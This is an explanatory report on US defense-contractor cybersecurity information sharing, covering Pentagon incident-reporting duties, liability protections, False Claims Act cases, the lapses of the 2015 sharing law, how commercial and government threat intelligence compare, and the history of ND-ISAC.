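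CISA inherited the program when it became the department's cybersecurity agency in 2018. Three providers, AT&T, Lumen and Viasat, were still offering the service in May 2021, according to a CISA fact sheet. The agency called the service the only commercial product that used sensitive and classified threat information to protect networks, but the fact sheet has no figures for customers, detections or attacks that only the classified data had stopped.

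It is unclear when or why the program ended. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* page now carries a notice that archived material may not reflect current programs, but it gives no closing date or explanation. The page only reproduces the summary of the 2013 privacy assessment, so the notice does not prove that the service has ended. The NSA has since offered contractors free domain filtering, which would have given them less reason to pay a provider, but CISA's page does not link that offer to the program's end.

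## 2012–2016: Compulsory incident reports and legal protection

The internet providers' filters carried the government's warnings to contractors, but the Pentagon still relied on contractors to report their own break-ins voluntarily. Many executives were reluctant to do so. Between 2012 and 2016, the Pentagon and Congress made these reports compulsory for contractors that hold sensitive military information. Congress also gave some of those contractors protection from lawsuits.

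### How reporting became compulsory

A May 2012 rule made the DIB Cybersecurity Program permanent and opened it to all eligible cleared contractors, but membership stayed voluntary. The Pentagon's final version of the rule took effect in October 2013. Commenters and outside experts still had doubts about liability and fairness, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Cyber Info Sharing Raises Privacy, Liability, Fairness Questions*. For instance, a company outside the program might suspect that members would have an edge in bidding. Under the current rule in the eCFR, membership is not meant to give anyone an unfair advantage in competing for contracts.

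Compulsory reporting began separately from the voluntary program. In January 2013 Congress ordered the Pentagon to make cleared contractors report successful break-ins to networks holding the Pentagon's information. That November the Pentagon issued the first version of the reporting clause, which applied to technical information with military or space uses. Any company that accepted a contract containing the clause now had a duty to report, even if it was not cleared and did not belong to the program.

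In September 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee published an investigation of the companies that move troops and equipment for US Transportation Command. It found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into those companies' systems at least 20 times in about a year, and that the command knew of only two cases. The FBI or other parts of the Pentagon knew of several more but had not told the command, so requiring companies to report intrusions could solve only part of the problem.

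Congress responded that December with the law now at 10 U.S.C. 391, which covers "operationally critical" contractors, the companies that the Pentagon designates as critical suppliers of air and sea transport or other logistics for a military operation. In November 2015 Congress moved cleared contractors' reporting duty to 10 U.S.C. 393 and added protection from lawsuits to both statutes.

The Pentagon meanwhile widened the clause. An interim version in August 2015 extended it beyond technical information, and the final version in the Federal Register (2016) brought in every category of controlled unclassified information. It exempted contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, such as an ordinary office printer. Three overlapping duties were now in place:

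| Source of the duty | Who must report | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 391 | Contractors designated operationally critical | A cyber incident on any of their networks |
| 10 U.S.C. 393 | Cleared contractors | A successful break-in to a network holding certain Pentagon information |
| Reporting clause | Any contractor or subcontractor whose contract contains it | An incident affecting protected information, the systems that hold it, or critical support to military operations |

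All three kinds of report go to DCISE, according to DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*.

The Pentagon's rule also extends the reporting duty beyond ordinary contracts to grants, cooperative agreements and "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of contract that the Pentagon often uses for research and prototypes.

### A breach at the aircraft-parts maker

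Suppose the parts maker's security staff find the hidden program on the buyer's computer at nine on a Tuesday morning. The computer is on the same network as the server that holds the wing drawings, and the staff don't yet know whether the intruder copied any.

**Deciding whether to report.** The company has to report anyway, because the clause's current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), doesn't require proof of theft. A report would probably have been voluntary if the company's mail filter had stopped the fake invoice before anyone opened it. The infection might also fall outside the duty to report if the drawings were on a separate network that the buyer's computer couldn't reach, but the company would have to investigate to be sure.

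A company has to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, so one that discovers an intruder at nine on Tuesday morning has until nine on Friday morning. The clause doesn't define discovery, which could mean the first automated alert or the moment an analyst confirms that the alert is real. The 72 hours include weekends. A company that finds an intruder on a Friday evening has to report by Monday evening, and a small company's only computer technician may be away for most of that time.

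The clause requires the person filing a report to have a "medium assurance certificate", a digital identity that an approved vendor issues after checking who the applicant is. If a company first applies after a breach, waiting for the certificate can use up much of the three days it has to report. The Pentagon revised its rule in 2024 to require an account on its purchasing website instead, but the clause, revised that May, still requires the certificate. Until the Pentagon reconciles the two, a cautious contractor will have both. The rule also lets a company authorize an outside security provider to file for it.

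**The review and the report.** By Friday the company must have started looking for signs that the intruder reached protected information. It has to identify the affected computers, servers, accounts and data, and check other systems that the intruder could have entered from them. For operationally critical contractors, U.S. Code's *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems* lists what a report must contain:

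- the effect on the company's ability to perform its contracts
- the technique the attacker used
- a sample of any malicious software the company has isolated
- a summary of the information compromised

A company seldom knows all this after three days. Its first report often describes mostly the attacker, and it may not account for the stolen drawings until weeks later.

The company sends a copy of the malicious program to DC3 for analysis. The clause forbids sending it to the contracting officer, the Pentagon official who manages the contract, whose computer it might infect.

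A disk image is a complete copy of a computer's storage, often including traces of deleted files. The company must preserve images of every system it knows was affected, along with relevant recordings of network traffic, for at least 90 days after it files the report. This gives the Pentagon time to decide whether to request them.

If the intruder reached 12 computers, the company has to copy all 12 before wiping them. Wiping them immediately would get them back into production sooner, but it would destroy the evidence of which drawings the intruder opened. At one terabyte each, the copies would take up 12 terabytes, and a small shop may need to hire a specialist to make them.

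**Pentagon access.** If the Pentagon asks for further information or equipment that it needs for a forensic analysis, the clause obliges the company to provide it. If the Pentagon decides to assess the damage to a weapons program, it can also ask for everything the company preserved. The statute for operationally critical contractors is narrower. They have to give access only so that the Pentagon can determine whether an intruder took information created by or for the Pentagon, and if so, what. A shipping company therefore has firmer grounds under the statute than under the clause for refusing a general search of its network.

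**Subcontractors.** If the parts maker sends its drawings to a small firm that coats the finished parts, it must include the clause in that firm's contract, changing only the names of the parties. If someone breaks into the coating firm, the firm reports directly to the Pentagon and gives the report's number to the parts maker, which passes it up the chain to the prime contractor.

The clause doesn't require the coating firm to tell the parts maker which drawings the intruder took. The Pentagon's rule goes further and requires subcontractors to report incidents to the prime contractor as well, but it doesn't specify how much detail they must give. A subcontractor may hesitate to describe its security failures to a customer that could replace it. But a prime contractor with only a report number can't tell whether to redesign a part or check its own connection to the subcontractor.

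### Legal protection for companies that report

Under 10 U.S.C. 391, operationally critical contractors cannot be sued for complying with the reporting requirements, and courts must promptly dismiss any such lawsuit. Since 2021 the protection has also covered compliance with the reporting clause. Section 393 gives cleared contractors a similar protection (U.S. Code, 2023).

The exception is willful misconduct, which is hard to prove. A plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Naming the wrong computer in a hurried report would fall far short of that standard.

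The two statutes protect only contractors that are cleared or designated operationally critical, and most of the companies that the clause may cover have no clearance. An uncleared machine shop must report an incident within the same 72 hours as Lockheed Martin, but neither statute protects it unless the Pentagon has designated it operationally critical.

Protected companies can still be sued over the breach itself. If the intruder also took employees' bank details, the employees could sue over the poor security that let the intruder in, because that suit would not concern the company's compliance with a reporting requirement. A customer whose designs were on the server could do the same.

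The Pentagon can do more with a report than warn other companies. It may give counterintelligence and law enforcement investigators information that identifies the company that filed it. The clause treats the report itself as information created by or for the Pentagon, which officials may use for "any other lawful Government purpose", subject to other legal limits. Neither the statutes nor the clause rules out using the report to investigate that company.

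Under the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, an incident that a company reports is not, by itself, evidence that its security was inadequate. A contracting officer therefore can't treat every victim as negligent, but can still ask what security the company had.

### The burden and the Pentagon's reasons

When the Pentagon widened the clause in August 2015, it estimated that the change might apply to 10,000 contractors, fewer than half of them small businesses. Its later estimate of 80,000 is an upper bound, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if the true number is near 80,000, officials greatly underestimated how many companies the change would affect.

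That cost depends little on how many reports a company files. Even a company that never has a breach needs a certificate, someone who can be reached on weekends, and the means to copy disks. The same clause also requires companies to secure their systems to the standard in NIST Special Publication 800-171, a federal list of security requirements. A Pentagon deviation currently applies a version with 110 requirements, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Complying with the standard can cost far more than filling in a report. The Pentagon later made many contractors prove their compliance through its certification program.

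Reporting to the Pentagon doesn't replace a company's other reporting duties, which both the clause and the rule leave in force. If the parts maker is listed on a stock exchange, it must disclose a breach to investors within four business days of deciding that the breach is material. State laws may require it to notify employees whose personal data the intruder took. If the intruder reached a classified system, the company must also report to DCSA. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements in effect, administered by 22 agencies, though few companies would be subject to more than a handful.

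The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will add another reporting duty. It ordered CISA to require companies in critical industries, including defense, to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations and cost industry an estimated $1.4 billion over 11 years, an average of about $400 per organization per year, though the cost would fall unevenly. The final rule missed its October 2025 deadline and had been under White House review since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A defense contractor could avoid reporting twice only if CISA and the Pentagon agreed that their requirements were similar enough and arranged to exchange the reports.

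The Pentagon requires reports mainly because it needs to know what information it has lost. Officials can change a radar's design or alter a military plan in response to a theft only if they know an adversary has the details. A voluntary program can't reliably provide that knowledge, because the companies with the most embarrassing losses have the most reason to keep quiet. The Transportation Command cases are the best evidence for requiring reports, since the command depended on companies but hadn't heard about most of their break-ins.

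Mandatory reporting is less obviously useful for warning other contractors. A single malicious domain name, sent an hour after discovery, could help them more than a full report on the third day. The rule encourages companies to volunteer such indicators, but a company busy preserving disk images and consulting lawyers may not do so. It may also want its lawyers to approve anything it sends.

### False Claims Act cases

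Reporting a breach can also raise questions about whether the contractor's security ever met the terms of its contract. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that makes a false claim for payment knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor that bills the Pentagon while ignoring the security requirements in the clause may be liable even if it is never hacked. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

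In October 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their security or fail to report incidents. Several defense contractors have since settled without a court finding them liable.

Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 in a case brought by a former cybersecurity manager, who alleged that it had misrepresented its security to the Pentagon and NASA. Raytheon and Nightwing, which bought part of Raytheon's cybersecurity business, paid $8.4 million in May 2025 over the security of a development system used on 29 Pentagon contracts. Penn State paid $1.25 million in 2024, and Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025. Small suppliers aren't exempt. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, paid about $421,000 in December 2025 over its protection of drawings for military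 parts.

The case of MorseCorp, a Massachusetts contractor, shows that prosecutors look at what a company told the Pentagon and how long it left a known error in place. In 2021 MorseCorp reported a security score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142 in July 2022. MorseCorp didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million over the allegations in March 2025.

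Most of these settlements began with employees, so a company can't avoid a case just by staying quiet about a breach. Its own security manager may already have the evidence. Concealing a reportable incident could make matters worse, because the Justice Department also targets failure to report.

The Justice Department has also given companies some credit for disclosing problems. Aero Turbine, which maintains military aircraft engines, and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million in July 2025 over missing security measures and the release of sensitive files to a software company in Egypt. The department credited them with disclosing the problems and cooperating, but an executive deciding whether to voluntarily report a doubtful incident might give more weight to the payment than to the credit.

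The deterrent probably affects voluntary reports most. A lawyer can tell a client that a compulsory report is unavoidable, but may see only risk in volunteering a near miss that reveals an unpatched server. Companies with poor security have the most to fear from a visit by forensic analysts, and they are also the most likely to have a breach. No public figures exist on incidents that contractors have withheld for this reason, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

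### The 2015 sharing law

In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies in every industry to exchange threat information voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) contrasts the act's continual sharing in every direction with the occasional one-way reports that the 2022 incident-reporting law will require.

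Suppose a rival aircraft company finds the fake supplier's domain in its logs and wants to tell the parts maker. Without the sharing law, its lawyers might worry about an antitrust complaint, because the two companies compete, or a lawsuit from someone whose data was in the logs. The law removes antitrust liability for this kind of exchange and protects the company from lawsuits over it. It also authorizes companies to monitor their own networks, or hire someone else to do it, even if other laws might seem to prohibit that.

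If the rival also sends the domain to the government, the information is exempt from disclosure under federal and state public-records laws. Sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential. The law also restricts regulators' use of the information, according to a legal update on Mondaq. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. For example, it could share the address that sent the fake invoice but should delete the name of the buyer who received it. Recent inspector general reviews have not found that participants shared personal information in violation of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

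The law protects a company from lawsuits over sharing a warning, but not from claims that it left its network open. To get this protection, a company that sends indicators to the government electronically generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system. Indicators sent only to DCISE usually do not qualify for it, though they can qualify for other protections, such as the exemption from public-records requests. This is one reason the separate protections in sections 391 and 393 matter to contractors.

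Much of the sharing between the Pentagon and its contractors doesn't depend on the 2015 law. The reporting duties come from contracts and from sections 391 and 393. Members of the DIB Cybersecurity Program exchange information under their own agreements with the Pentagon, a practice that began seven years before the law. DCISE can also keep sending warnings if the law expires. Contractors that exchange information directly with one another, including through the National Defense ISAC, would lose more if it did, because their agreements with the Pentagon give them no antitrust protection for those exchanges.

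### The end of the advisory council's protections

Companies and officials also lost an older legal protection in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Federal law generally requires a group that gives an agency joint advice to announce its meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. The council had been exempt since 2006, so defense companies and officials could meet in private to discuss weaknesses common to several companies.

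After the council ended, contractors could still report breaches and send indicators, because the law on advisory groups doesn't apply to a company that only gives an agency facts. But their lawyers now had to consider whether group discussions with officials should have been public, for example if six contractors said that they all relied on the same vulnerable supplier and recommended what to do about it. The 2015 law protects the sharing of indicators and defenses, but it doesn't exempt joint advice from the open-meeting rules. Trade press reported in early 2026 that the department was preparing a replacement for the council.

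### Lapses, short renewals and the December deadline

Congress had set the 2015 law to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. A funding bill revived it six weeks later, on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy). It lapsed again until February 3, when another spending bill extended it to September 30 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap bill then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

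Companies could still share during the lapses, but without assurance that the law would protect new exchanges. The February bill applies retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). If so, a company that shared an indicator in October 2025 is protected. But its lawyers couldn't have known that at the time, and they can't count on Congress to cover a future lapse retroactively.

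CISA planned to keep its automated system for exchanging indicators online despite the law's first lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that the agency's core powers come from a different law.

Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He objects to CISA's past contacts with social media companies about posts on the 2020 election and COVID-19, which he regards as pressure to censor. He told Roll Call that he wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

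Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Paul was confusing the sharing law with the agency with the same initials. The two are legally separate, and removing the sharing law's protections would not stop an official from calling a social media company. Paul's demand makes sense mainly as leverage, because a popular bill is one of the few that could carry his amendment into law. Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the law through fiscal 2035, one of them without changes. Trump administration cyber officials have also asked for a straightforward extension.

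Industry has tried to bypass the committee through the annual defense bill. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked the bill's negotiators for a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that defenders have to share information faster because AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses so quickly, and that defenders will do so only if they are sure of their legal position. The extension is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version.

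There is little evidence so far that the uncertainty has done much harm. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share and that the market for outside cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the law's authorizations. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from sharing.

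The members of Daniel's group already had agreements, habits and lawyers when the law first lapsed, so they were the companies least likely to stop sharing. A manufacturer considering joining its first sharing group could easily put off the decision, and nobody would record that as a loss. Daniel also saw fewer alerts from CISA, but attributed this to cuts in staff and money. Anyone comparing the volume of sharing before and after September 2025 would have to separate the effect of those cuts from the effect of the lapses.

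Wiley Rein credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone companies. As evidence, the firm quotes an FBI official who praised the companies for inviting in the bureau's technical teams. This shows that cooperation helped contain the hackers, but the quoted official doesn't mention the law, and the companies might have cooperated without it.

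By late November 2026 the House and Senate had not settled the matter. Unless Congress acts, the law's protections for new sharing will lapse for a third time after December 11. The parts maker would still have to report a breach to the Pentagon within 72 hours, but its rival would again need a lawyer's opinion before warning the parts maker about a domain.

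## From 2013: Government indicators beside commercial threat intelligence

In February 2013, President Obama ordered the government to open its classified filtering service to every critical industry. About a week later, the American security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant traced the group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese military, located the unit's building in Shanghai, and counted at least 141 organizations that had lost data to the group. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators, including domains and file fingerprints, for anyone to download.

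Five years earlier, the Pentagon had given chief executives temporary clearances before telling them about attacks like these. Mandiant's evidence was unclassified because much of it came from investigating break-ins for paying clients. A machine shop could load the indicators into its firewall the same day and forward them to its suppliers. But the hackers could read the report too, and Mandiant acknowledged that they would probably change their methods. The NSA keeps its own indicators classified to avoid that.

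Mandiant and competitors such as CrowdStrike sell threat intelligence, which is information about attackers that helps a company defend itself. They publish a small part of it as advertising and sell the rest by subscription. License terms usually keep researchers from seeing the paid part. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues got access for *A different cup of TI?* (2020) because one of them interned at an organization that subscribed to two leading vendors. They analyzed 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018 and interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence.

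### What intelligence agencies and vendors can each see

Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and breaking into foreign networks. An agency inside a hacking group's systems may be able to read the group's plans and target list, or find a domain it has registered but not yet used. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of a Russian group known as Cozy Bear and into a security camera near its office, according to a 2018 investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant. They saw the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans.

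A vendor usually learns of an attack when it reaches a customer. Suppose hackers register the fake supplier's domain on Monday and email the invoice to the aircraft-parts maker on Thursday. An agency reading the hackers' messages could know about the domain three days before any vendor did. Some vendors alert customers to new domains that imitate the customer's own name, but this one imitates a supplier's.

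Vendors can see more of what happens inside American companies' networks than the government can. They run monitoring equipment on their clients' networks, and what they find at one client can protect the rest. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, and the law restricts its monitoring of domestic networks, so it can lose track of foreign hackers who work from a rented server in the United States. FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, was investigating a breach of its own network in December 2020 when it discovered that Russian hackers had been spreading malware through updates to SolarWinds, a widely used network-management program. By then the hackers had been inside several federal agencies' networks for months.

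DCISE combines government intelligence with contractors' reports from their own networks, so it has some of both views. If its data differ from what vendors sell, the contractors' reports may explain the difference as much as the government intelligence does. But neither DCISE nor vendors can easily see threats to a forty-person company that buys no monitoring and reports nothing.

### Getting an indicator out of a classified system

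Before the government can put a secret indicator in an ordinary email, officials have to decide that releasing it won't expose the source. *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, describes how CISA analysts compiled information from classified sources, removed the sensitive parts, and entered the declassified indicators on an unclassified system. The background could stay classified, so a contractor might receive a domain to block without learning who used it or why anyone considered it dangerous.

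DCISE also sends contractors downgraded classified information, according to DC3. Each review or handover adds delay, and even unclassified warnings can be slow. According to Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026), the Treasury's security center passed a warning on December 30, 2024, to the office that deals with banks, which sent the indicators to the banks on January 3. New Year's Day accounts for some of the four-day gap, but a delay that long gives attackers time to act.

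Auditors have mostly been satisfied with the government's speed. DoD OIG's *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements* found that the NSA and DC3 shared indicators on time, although neither had met all of the law's requirements. But the standard for timeliness only requires sharing "as quickly as operationally practical", so an indicator that spent three weeks in declassification could count as timely. In 2019 a joint report by several agencies' inspectors general still listed classification levels as a barrier, according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019).

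Enhanced Cybersecurity Services put classified indicators into internet providers' filters without declassifying them. CISA shut the program down in December 2023, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), though CISA's web page on the program gives no closing date. CISA shared 13,163 classified indicators through the program in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023, then none in 2024. It concluded that using classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted".

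This is the most direct official judgment on whether classified indicators were worth using, and it came from the agency that ran the program. But CISA was weighing known costs against successes it could only assume, so its judgment doesn't settle the question. The inspector general had warned in 2014 that the department couldn't measure the indicators' effectiveness, and there is no sign that it ever became able to. The judgment also covers only CISA's own use of classified indicators, not the NSA's free domain filter.

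### Price, context, permission and speed

Joining the DIB Cybersecurity Program costs a few hundred dollars for a digital certificate, Kalka told Host (2026) in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*. The leading vendors in Bouwman and colleagues' price survey charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Prices were negotiable, and one customer said a quote was cut to a tenth, but even $10,000 is a lot for a machine shop with one computer technician. Such a shop mostly depends on free public lists and what its security software blocks, so it could benefit even from a DCISE indicator that every vendor has listed for weeks.

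All 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed valued context, meaning an explanation of what an indicator is and why it matters. Vendors supply it in long reports, and their contracts typically let a customer put about ten questions a year to the vendor's analysts. DCISE's longer reports also provide context, and the NSA discusses threats with companies' analysts. Vendors can usually explain more of what they know about an attacker to an uncleared customer than the government can, though the government may know more than any vendor.

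Vendors' licenses forbid sharing with third parties, so a contractor is generally no freer to send its subcontractors a paid indicator than one from DCISE.

There is little evidence on the speed of either. When the two vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other, but there were only 44 such cases. One security manager at an oil and gas company said other companies in the industry often warned him before his paid vendors did.

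DCISE's best-documented lead over public information is one day. According to DC3's *Annual Report 2024*, DCISE sent contractors indicators connected with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that exploited a flaw in F5 network equipment, on January 19, 2024, one day before details of the flaw were widely available. A prime contractor with analysts on duty could have blocked the addresses and searched its logs in that time. DC3 chose the example for its own annual report, so it is weak evidence of DCISE's usual speed.

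### The 95 percent claim

Kalka's claim that DCISE's threat data is 95 percent unique compared with commercial sources also appears in Host's May 2026 article, but the summary at the top has "up to 95 percent". That is a weaker claim, because it could refer to DCISE's best month or its most unusual kind of indicator. The article doesn't explain which vendors DCISE compared its data with, or whether it checked for matches on the day it released an indicator or months later.

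*Helping hands*, a study of volunteers who shared data on pandemic-related scams, shows how much the choice of data can change such a figure. Existing abuse-detection systems already covered 58.4 percent of the domains on the group's blocklist, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19. The group could truthfully have advertised its data as "up to 75 percent" new, even though the COVID-19 domains made up less than 4 percent of the list.

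The 95 percent figure is believable but not remarkable when compared with academic measurements. Over five months in 2018, the two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues examined had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13 percent of the smaller vendor's list and 1.3 percent of the larger one's. The smaller vendor could therefore have called its data 87 percent unique, and the larger almost 99 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of either vendor's indicators appeared on four large free lists.

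The result was similar for 22 hacking groups that both vendors tracked by name. On average, only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the indicators for a group came from both vendors, depending on whether they were internet addresses, domains or file fingerprints. The highest overlap for any group was 21 percent. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), an earlier comparison of public and commercial feeds, also found that such data had serious limits for its intended purposes.

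If each vendor saw most of a group's activity, their lists would look alike. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for one group and 60 appear on both lists, which is about 3 percent of the combined total. Ecologists use this kind of overlap between two catches to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the vendors found their indicators independently, 60 matches would imply that the group has nearly 17,000 indicators and that each vendor sees about 6 percent of them. Vendors with different customers would overlap less than chance predicts, so the real total could be much smaller. Even if it were a third as large, each vendor would miss more than four-fifths of the indicators.

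This supports Kalka's case for joining, because even an expensive subscription probably leaves large gaps that DCISE could help fill. It also suggests that DCISE misses a great deal too. DCISE's 95 percent figure would be more impressive if it came from a comparison with a dozen vendors at once than with a single vendor.

Still, a unique indicator isn't necessarily useful. A list of randomly invented domains would be 100 percent unique but useless. The table below compares two hypothetical feeds that the parts maker might receive for a year, on top of what it already has.

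| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New to the company | 950 | 400 |
| New indicators that attackers use against the company | 2 | 12 |
| Of those, received before the attack | 1 | 8 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |

Feed B gives the company eight chances to block an attack and Feed A gives it one, even though Feed A is 95 percent unique and Feed B is 40 percent unique. If each false alarm takes half an hour to check, staff also spend 20 hours on Feed A's false alarms, compared with five on Feed B's.

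Professional buyers seem to care more about that staff time than about coverage. The buyers Bouwman and colleagues interviewed preferred small, carefully chosen feeds, and the head of one internet provider's security center said that a paid source had "negative value" because its alarms were mostly false. The buyers seldom measured whether a feed caught attacks, so vendors don't have much better evidence of their feeds' value than DCISE does.

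DCISE issued 64,399 indicators in 2024, according to DC3. To show how useful they were, DCISE would have to count how many appeared on members' networks, how many of those the members' other sources had missed, and how many arrived in time. Carnegie Mellon's evaluation of the 2011 pilot came closest to doing this, and the yes-or-no field on DCISE's incident form could provide some of the data.

### The government's automated feed

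The 2015 sharing law required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that could receive indicators from companies and pass them on in real time. That system, Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016 and is free and unclassified. Members' software downloads indicators from it in a standard format, so no one has to copy them out of an email. DC3 and the NSA contribute to it, so some Pentagon information reaches companies outside the DIB Cybersecurity Program.

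Participation peaked in 2020, according to the figures in DHS OIG's 2025 report:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume fell in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a commercial cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on its customers' data. The platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Without its data, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

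Even 10.3 million probably overstates the number of separate indicators. It is the sum of the feed's three collections, and the platform added more than 4 million to each of the two largest. If it added the same indicators to both, the total counts them twice. Auditors also couldn't trace the totals reported for 2019 and 2020 back to the underlying records, and CISA staff had no direct access to the databases, according to DHS OIG's 2022 report.

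IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a report by seven agencies' inspectors general, concluded that federal sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. The growth of the government's feed is weak support for that conclusion, since nearly all of it came from one company. The growth also makes government and commercial intelligence harder to distinguish, because most of what the feed carried in 2024 was private-sector data.

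In the 2022 review, most of the eight organizations interviewed said the feed's information wasn't consistently useful. Most indicators came without enough context to act on, and some were false alarms, including harmless addresses that a company might have blocked by mistake. CISA responded with a list of known safe addresses and, in March 2022, a new version of the system that scores how well other sources support each indicator.

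Despite the improvements, the Treasury's security center chose not to connect to the feed in 2023 or 2024 because the new version still produced too many indicators it couldn't act on, according to Treasury OIG. Instead, it got the department's indicators through a service that combines several sources. CISA's users told the agency they could cope with the volume, but not with poor labeling. A defense contractor that can't separate threats to its industry from threats to hospitals may have to check every indicator or ignore the feed.

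The private participants interviewed for the 2025 review were more positive, calling the feed useful and effective. But the auditors had asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Participants who liked the feed may have been more willing to reply. CISA also didn't design the system to record whether anyone used an indicator, so its data can't show how useful the feed was.

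Running the feed costs about $1 million a month. That was roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants in 2024, about the price of a lower-priced subscription from a leading vendor. The cost per user is lower, because other organizations receive the data through industry sharing groups and commercial products. In 2025 CISA promised the inspector general that it would finish weighing the feed's costs against its benefits by June 30, 2026.

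## Contractors share with one another: the National Defense ISAC

Security staff at several defense contractors began informally warning one another about intruders in about 2005, two years before the Pentagon launched its own effort to warn contractors. Their group is now part of the National Defense ISAC (ND-ISAC), a nonprofit association that contractors run and fund.

### From an informal group to a national association

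Defense contractors modeled their information sharing on a forum from the telephone industry. The Network Security Information Exchange, where phone companies and federal agencies discussed threats to the public network, grew out of a task force that a presidential advisory committee set up in 1990, according to CISA's *Network Security Information Exchange* (2021). Some defense contractors belonged to that forum and wanted one for their own industry, according to ND-ISAC's *Full History of NDISAC*.

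The association's own accounts date the start of the contractors' group anywhere from 2005 to 2007. They agree that it took the name Defense Security Information Exchange in 2007 and then operated for years as a working group of a trade association, the National Defense Industrial Association. In March 2015 the members incorporated it as a separate nonprofit. In September 2017 they voted to merge it into a new organization, the National Defense ISAC, which would also cover physical security and insider threats and admit more suppliers (ND-ISAC, *DIB-ISAO Transition to NDISAC*). That December the existing ISACs unanimously voted to admit the new organization to their umbrella body, the National Council of ISACs (2017).

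These changes left several bodies with similar names:

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| Defense Security Information Exchange | The original group, mainly for prime contractors; since 2017 a part of the National Defense ISAC |
| DIB-ISAO | The nonprofit that housed the exchange from 2015 to 2017 |
| National Defense ISAC | The association that companies join today |
| Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council | A council that represents the industry in policy discussions with the government |
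| DCISE | The Pentagon office that exchanges threat information with contractors |

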